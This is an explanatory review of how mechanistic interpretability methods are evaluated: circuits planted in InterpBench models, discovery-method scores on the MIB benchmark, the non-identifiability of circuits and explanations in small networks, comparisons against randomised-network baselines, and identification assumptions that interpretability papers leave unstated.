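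1. Take a high-level model with a known circuit, usually a program compiled by Tracr.
2. Map each head and MLP in its circuit to a component in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, so some of them are left without a counterpart.
3. Pick two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run both models on b, but replace one high-level variable, and the component mapped to it, with the values they take on s. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
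4. Make the same kind of swap in a component that has no counterpart. The answer should still be the right one for b, so penalise any change.
5. Train the transformer on ordinary inputs as well, without swaps.

If M(b; V ← s) is a model's output on b with V taking its value from s, steps 3 and 4 minimise

Σ Loss( M_high(b; V ← s), M_low(b; Π(V) ← s) )

Σ Loss( y_b, M_low(b; U ← s) )

where Π(V) is the component mapped to variable V, U is a component outside the circuit, and y_b is the right answer for b.

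Step 4 is new, and an invented example shows why it matters. A program computes 3x + 2, with 3x as its only variable. The network always gets the same answer by adding the outputs of three components. The first, which is mapped to the variable, outputs 3x, and the other two output x and 2 − x. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, swapping the first component gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14. The program also gives 14 when 3x becomes 12, so the network passes step 3. But step 4 penalises the network because swapping the second component, which is supposed to be outside the circuit, changes the answer from 5 to 8.

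Gupta and colleagues found that without step 4, components outside the circuit affected the output. They trained their 16 main models with step 4 until every model passed both swap tests on every validation example.

A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. In the example, the last two components could end up fixed at 0 and 2, and setting the third to zero would then make the answer wrong. In the real models, components outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation but did under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The circuits are probably best understood as the set of components that carry information that varies with the input.

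The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. When pruned with ACDC, the new models also tracked the accuracy of naturally trained models more closely than the compiled models did.

### How discovery methods scored

InterpBench, the resulting collection, has 86 models. One performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task and the other 85 follow compiled programs. The collection has fewer distinct circuits than models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) considered 84 of the program-based models and excluded 48 because they had the same circuit as one of eight others. Planting a circuit also doesn't always work. When the same team trained models on 30 more programs, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

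Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on the 16 main models. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. ACDC did significantly better than two versions of subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components or edges it can switch off without changing the behaviour.

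Plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did poorly. The researchers noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they performed perfectly. EAP's low score may therefore partly reflect how they made the test models.

Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also measured how many edges each method got right when it could return no more edges than the true circuit has. The table gives medians.

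| Method | AUROC | Returned edges that are true (%) | True edges found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 50.0 | 36.2 |

A method can score a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit because true edges are rare, about 5.7% of all edges in the median model. Suppose 57 of 1,000 edges are true, and a method ranks 50 false edges above all of them but ranks the rest correctly. Its AUROC is 0.95, yet only 7 of its top 57 edges are true. In the test, even the best methods typically missed about 40% of the true edges. The largest of these models had 1,520 possible edges, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small.

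Even when the correct circuit is known, how methods rank can depend on how they are scored. Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network, which learns from connected data, on 25 known circuits and applied it to the 16 test models. The network had an AUROC of 0.946 when they calculated it from ten circuit sizes, slightly ahead of ACDC and EAP. It fell behind both when they used every possible cut-off and chose the network's settings again on that basis.

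### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. Four of its five models are natural: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth has a circuit for the indirect-object task, planted in the style of InterpBench. The other three tasks are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

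There is no correct circuit for the natural models, so the benchmark scores circuits by faithfulness, which it defines as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that behaves just like the full model on this measure has f = 1.

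Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly, even if they outdo the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so f = 1.4 is as bad as f = 0.6. CMD is the better guide for explaining what the model does, because a method can raise its CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers.

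EAP-IG did best on average across the natural models. It has two versions, one based on changes to the model's inputs and the other on changes to its internal activations. The next table compares results on the indirect-object task for the planted circuit and GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
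| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact activation patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the planted circuit's edges worse than chance. The researchers suggest they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. With only one planted circuit, it is hard to tell whether the result would recur.

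EAP with mean ablation had the opposite problem. It scored well on the planted circuit but poorly on GPT-2 small. This is partly because the benchmark replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from altered prompts, which favours methods that use the same kind of replacement.

### Finding where a model stores a variable

In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables inside the model. For addition, one variable might be whether to carry a one. To test a proposed location, they run the model on "17+25=" and replace the activations there with those from "30+47=", which needs no carry. If the location stores the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such tests that give the predicted answer.

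Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions in the model's activations, generally did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. For the position of the correct option in the easier science questions, for example, DAS averaged 76% across Gemma's layers, compared with 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features.

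All three methods scored only 31–33% for the carry variable in Gemma. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or Gemma may not add by carrying. Researchers can't tell which is true in a naturally trained model, but they would know the variable was there in a model built to contain it.

### Results added since the benchmark's release

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from four existing methods. On the indirect-object task, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen.

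Another team changed how it selected edges, partly by resampling the prompts and dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign. Its CMD generally matched or was slightly better than EAP-IG's, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.13–0.14 for EAP-IG. A third method, which scores whole paths through the model, had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. A method that works well on one natural model may therefore work poorly on another.

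None of the new circuit methods has a score on the planted circuit. The higher scores show that the teams' circuits perform the task better or behave more like the full model, but not that the teams identified the true edges more accurately.

A fourth team extended DAS with non-linear functions. This raised the average score from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a named city's country in Llama, but made no real difference for the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can appear to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use.

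### Faithful circuits with the wrong edges

The comparison between the planted circuit and GPT-2 small is confounded because it changes both the model and the measure. Tan and colleagues avoided this by applying both kinds of measure to the same 16 planted models. They summarised accuracy on the true edges with average precision, which weights the top of the ranking more heavily than AUROC does.

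| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Graph neural network | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.352 | 0.138 |

Subnetwork probing on components was the worst at finding true edges, but its circuits were more faithful than those from EAP or the graph neural network. This is possible because a set of edges can preserve a model's behaviour without being the set the full model uses. Subnetwork probing is also trained to preserve behaviour, whereas the graph neural network is trained to recover known edges.

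ACDC and EAP-IG did well on both measures, so faithfulness is still useful for judging a method. But a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small or Llama could contain many wrong edges without anyone knowing.

### Components with more than one role

Each InterpBench model performs one small task, and training discourages anything outside the circuit from affecting the output. In a language model, the same heads and MLPs contribute to many tasks, and some heads take over when others fail. A method that separates one circuit from a nearly inactive background may fail to separate it from other circuits that share its components.

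Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on their models won't find faithful circuits in state-of-the-art language models. That seems too strong, since exact activation patching did badly on *MIB*'s planted circuit but very well on GPT-2 small. Plain EAP also found faithful circuits in several natural models despite its poor results on InterpBench. Those circuits may have had the wrong edges, but a method could also fail on planted models because of some peculiarity of those models, such as their small gradients.

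A follow-up project used the same training method to build models with overlapping circuits. It began with four simple tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. After confirming that a transformer could learn each circuit separately, the researchers trained several into one model, with a token at the start of each prompt indicating the task. The circuits shared MLPs but not attention heads.

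They also changed the penalty for components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues had swapped these one at a time, which might allow two spare heads to carry the same information while a later MLP ignored whichever output differed. The new version swapped each unused component with 50% probability, so several were sometimes swapped at once.

The researchers hoped that individual neurons in the shared MLPs would take on several roles, as neurons in language models often do, but the project ended before they could check. Each task may have used separate neurons instead. The overlap was also simpler than in a language model, because every prompt had a label and required only one task. These models would test whether a method can handle a shared MLP, but not whether it can separate several computations performed on the same text.

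## Small networks in which many explanations fit

Researchers who run tests on planted circuits assume that each network has one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could ever identify just one circuit. In networks small enough to try every candidate explanation, they usually found many that passed perfectly.

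### Trying every explanation

The main task was exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers trained multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Such a network has only 18 connections, so a computer can test every sub-network. They searched in two directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They ran each sub-network on its own, with everything else deleted, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations.
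- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, swapping in those neurons' activations from other inputs, and a match had to pass every test.

The table gives the results for two XOR networks of this size.

| What the search counted | First network | Second network |
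|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 | 59 |
| Average number of readings per circuit | 536 | 1,936 |
| Formulas with a perfect match | 2 of 2 tested | 4 of 56 tested |
| Ways to match those formulas to neurons | 159 | 12 |

Each row shows a different kind of ambiguity: several circuits reproduce the behaviour, one circuit has several interpretations, several algorithms align with the same network, and one algorithm aligns with several sets of neurons. In the second network, each of the four successful formulas had two or four matches.

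When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone.

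### One neuron, two gates

Some of this ambiguity comes from how the researchers read a neuron as a gate. They choose a cut-off and count activations above it as 1. In one of the second network's circuits, both 0.69 and 0.23 were valid cut-offs for one neuron. The activations in this table are invented to fit those two cut-offs.

| Inputs | Activation | Read with cut-off 0.69 | Read with cut-off 0.23 |
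|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NOR ("neither") | NAND ("not both") |

XOR is true when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so a network can compute it from those two gates. Two neurons in the same layer can each be read as either gate, so there are two ways to assign NAND and NOR to them. The circuit has 24 valid readings, 12 for each assignment.

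Méloux and colleagues count these readings as incompatible because they assign different steps to the same neurons. But the neuron in the example has three levels and could be tracking how many inputs are 1. Both readings simplify this behavior because the rules require every neuron to be a two-valued gate. Some of the enormous counts therefore result from the language used for the explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level changes the interpretation. The several perfect circuits are harder to dismiss this way because they contain different parts of the network.

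### Why more data would not help

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of evidence could determine it uniquely. Unlike noise, non-identifiability can't be reduced by collecting more of that evidence, because the competing explanations make identical predictions about every possible observation. If circuits change because researchers scored the edges on too few prompts, the problem is noise, and using more prompts makes the scores more precise.

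Three of the same researchers give a minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. It outputs 1 if either component is 1. Deleting either component leaves a circuit that still gives the right output for both inputs. Since there are no other inputs to test, no further behavioural data could distinguish the two circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are interchangeable.

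A different kind of experiment does help. The researcher can hold X at 0 and force one component to 1.

| Explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both components passes every test. Adding interventions can never enlarge the set of explanations that pass, but it shrinks the set only if the new interventions distinguish between the remaining explanations. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which components duplicate each other, so finding those interventions is the hard part.

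### The same problem in language models

Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can look for counterexamples to the idea that only one circuit explains a behavior. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, even with all edges outside that circuit set to zero.

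This is good evidence that accuracy and sparsity do not single out a circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs two independent mechanisms. The search optimises each circuit for the task, so it could assemble a route that the intact model doesn't use. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the other circuit were a working backup, accuracy should have fallen less. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the leftover edges interfere.

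Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made an exhaustive search possible in pretrained models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. Each question required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from the first step alone made the model prefer the first step's answer (in this example, "France") for 28 of 32 questions across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to cause this change.

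Separate subsets of neurons can each change an answer without being rival explanations. Suppose "Paris" leads by 4, and replacing any one of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1.5. Replacing any three is then enough to change the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into four subsets that each do so, but the same explanation covers all four, which is that every neuron contributes a little. Yavuz's results mostly fit this explanation. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. That comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the data.

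### What narrows the choice

Interchange interventions exclude more explanations than deletion does, but their results depend on what counts as a match. Distributed alignment search usually looks for a variable along straight directions in a model's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction, some sufficiently complicated mapping will align any network with any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, the most important being that no layer loses information about the input.

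They then trained flexible mappings on Pythia models doing the indirect-object task. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions even when the models had random weights and could not do the task, so in those cases the algorithm must have come from the mapping.

Training history can help show whether an alignment reflects what a model has learned. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, Pythia-410M matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before it began to learn the task around step 3,000. Simpler mappings became accurate later, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model. A simple alignment that appears as the model learns the task is therefore much better evidence than a perfect score alone. The restriction to simple mappings still needs justification, since networks may not store all information linearly.

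In the XOR study, training to a much lower error only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, and did not reduce the number of matches for each algorithm. Training one network on several logic functions at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four functions, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, but they are also far larger, so it is unclear which effect would dominate.

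Agreement between independent measures can also exclude wrong explanations, which could match one measure by accident but are less likely to match several. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues combined attention scores, weights, ablations and an altered architecture. The measures must be comparable, though. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

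### Testing explanations on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. They averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations probably still depended on which words were present, and the probe could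 learn which words went with positive reviews.

They therefore propose comparing a trained network with randomised versions of itself. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are the fewest that can give a p below 0.05, and only if none of them matches.

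The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of named places | Pythia-160M | Clearly better by the final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT had beaten random guessing on sentiment, so the choice of baseline reversed the conclusion. The result shows that this probe can't distinguish what the trained layers computed from what was already available in the words, not that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

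The choice of null model depends on the question. For the place names, the researchers kept Pythia's trained token vectors and randomised only the later layers, because the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Other options include randomising a single block, rotating the activations, shuffling the labels, and using a partly trained model.

Yavuz gives an example of a problem that a matched random control would miss. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so they did not seem to carry information specific to Paris or Stockholm.

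The prefix-matching score does well against a random-network null, because untrained models score close to zero on all but very short sequences. But this is a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. The test can rule out an explanation that would fit any network, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network well.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

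If the evidence permits several explanations, a claim to have found *the* mechanism needs further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated such assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed them in part. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the measure from the claim, and three more did so partially.

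The paper lists three assumptions behind activation patching: that the circuit includes every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score doesn't test the first two, as the example with A and B shows. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were wrong.

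The audit is modest evidence of how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding. Some of the coding also seems harsh. They record no test that could have falsified the claims in *Interpretability in the Wild*, but Wang and colleagues searched for the worst failure of their circuit's completeness and reported a large one. That search directly tests the first assumption, though the paper doesn't label it that way.

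A follow-up in which two coders checked 30 papers also found no such section. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they had almost no chance of finding one. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't judge whether a patching result supports a claim about mechanism without knowing which alternatives the authors ruled out by assumption.

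### When a useful explanation is enough

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously in both papers, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control a system. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

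The pragmatic standard is sufficient when the tests cover the intended use. Either one-component circuit works for someone who only wants to predict the output of the network with A and B, or to run a smaller version of it, but not for someone who wants to stop the network from copying X. The circuit with only A implies that deleting A will stop the copying, but B will keep copying X. The explanation then fails the pragmatic standard, because its purpose was control and nobody had tested that kind of control.

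The same applies to inputs that nobody has tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions can support causal claims without necessarily letting researchers predict a model's behaviour. Safety claims often concern unusual situations, where an explanation that worked on ordinary prompts may be least reliable.

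An explanation that is useful within one model also doesn't show that two models share a mechanism. If each model has thousands of valid explanations, a researcher who searches both may well find a matching pair, even if the models work very differently. A chance match is much less likely if the researcher fixes the explanation and its test before examining the second model. The prefix-matching score can be fixed in advance because its target position is the same for every transformer.
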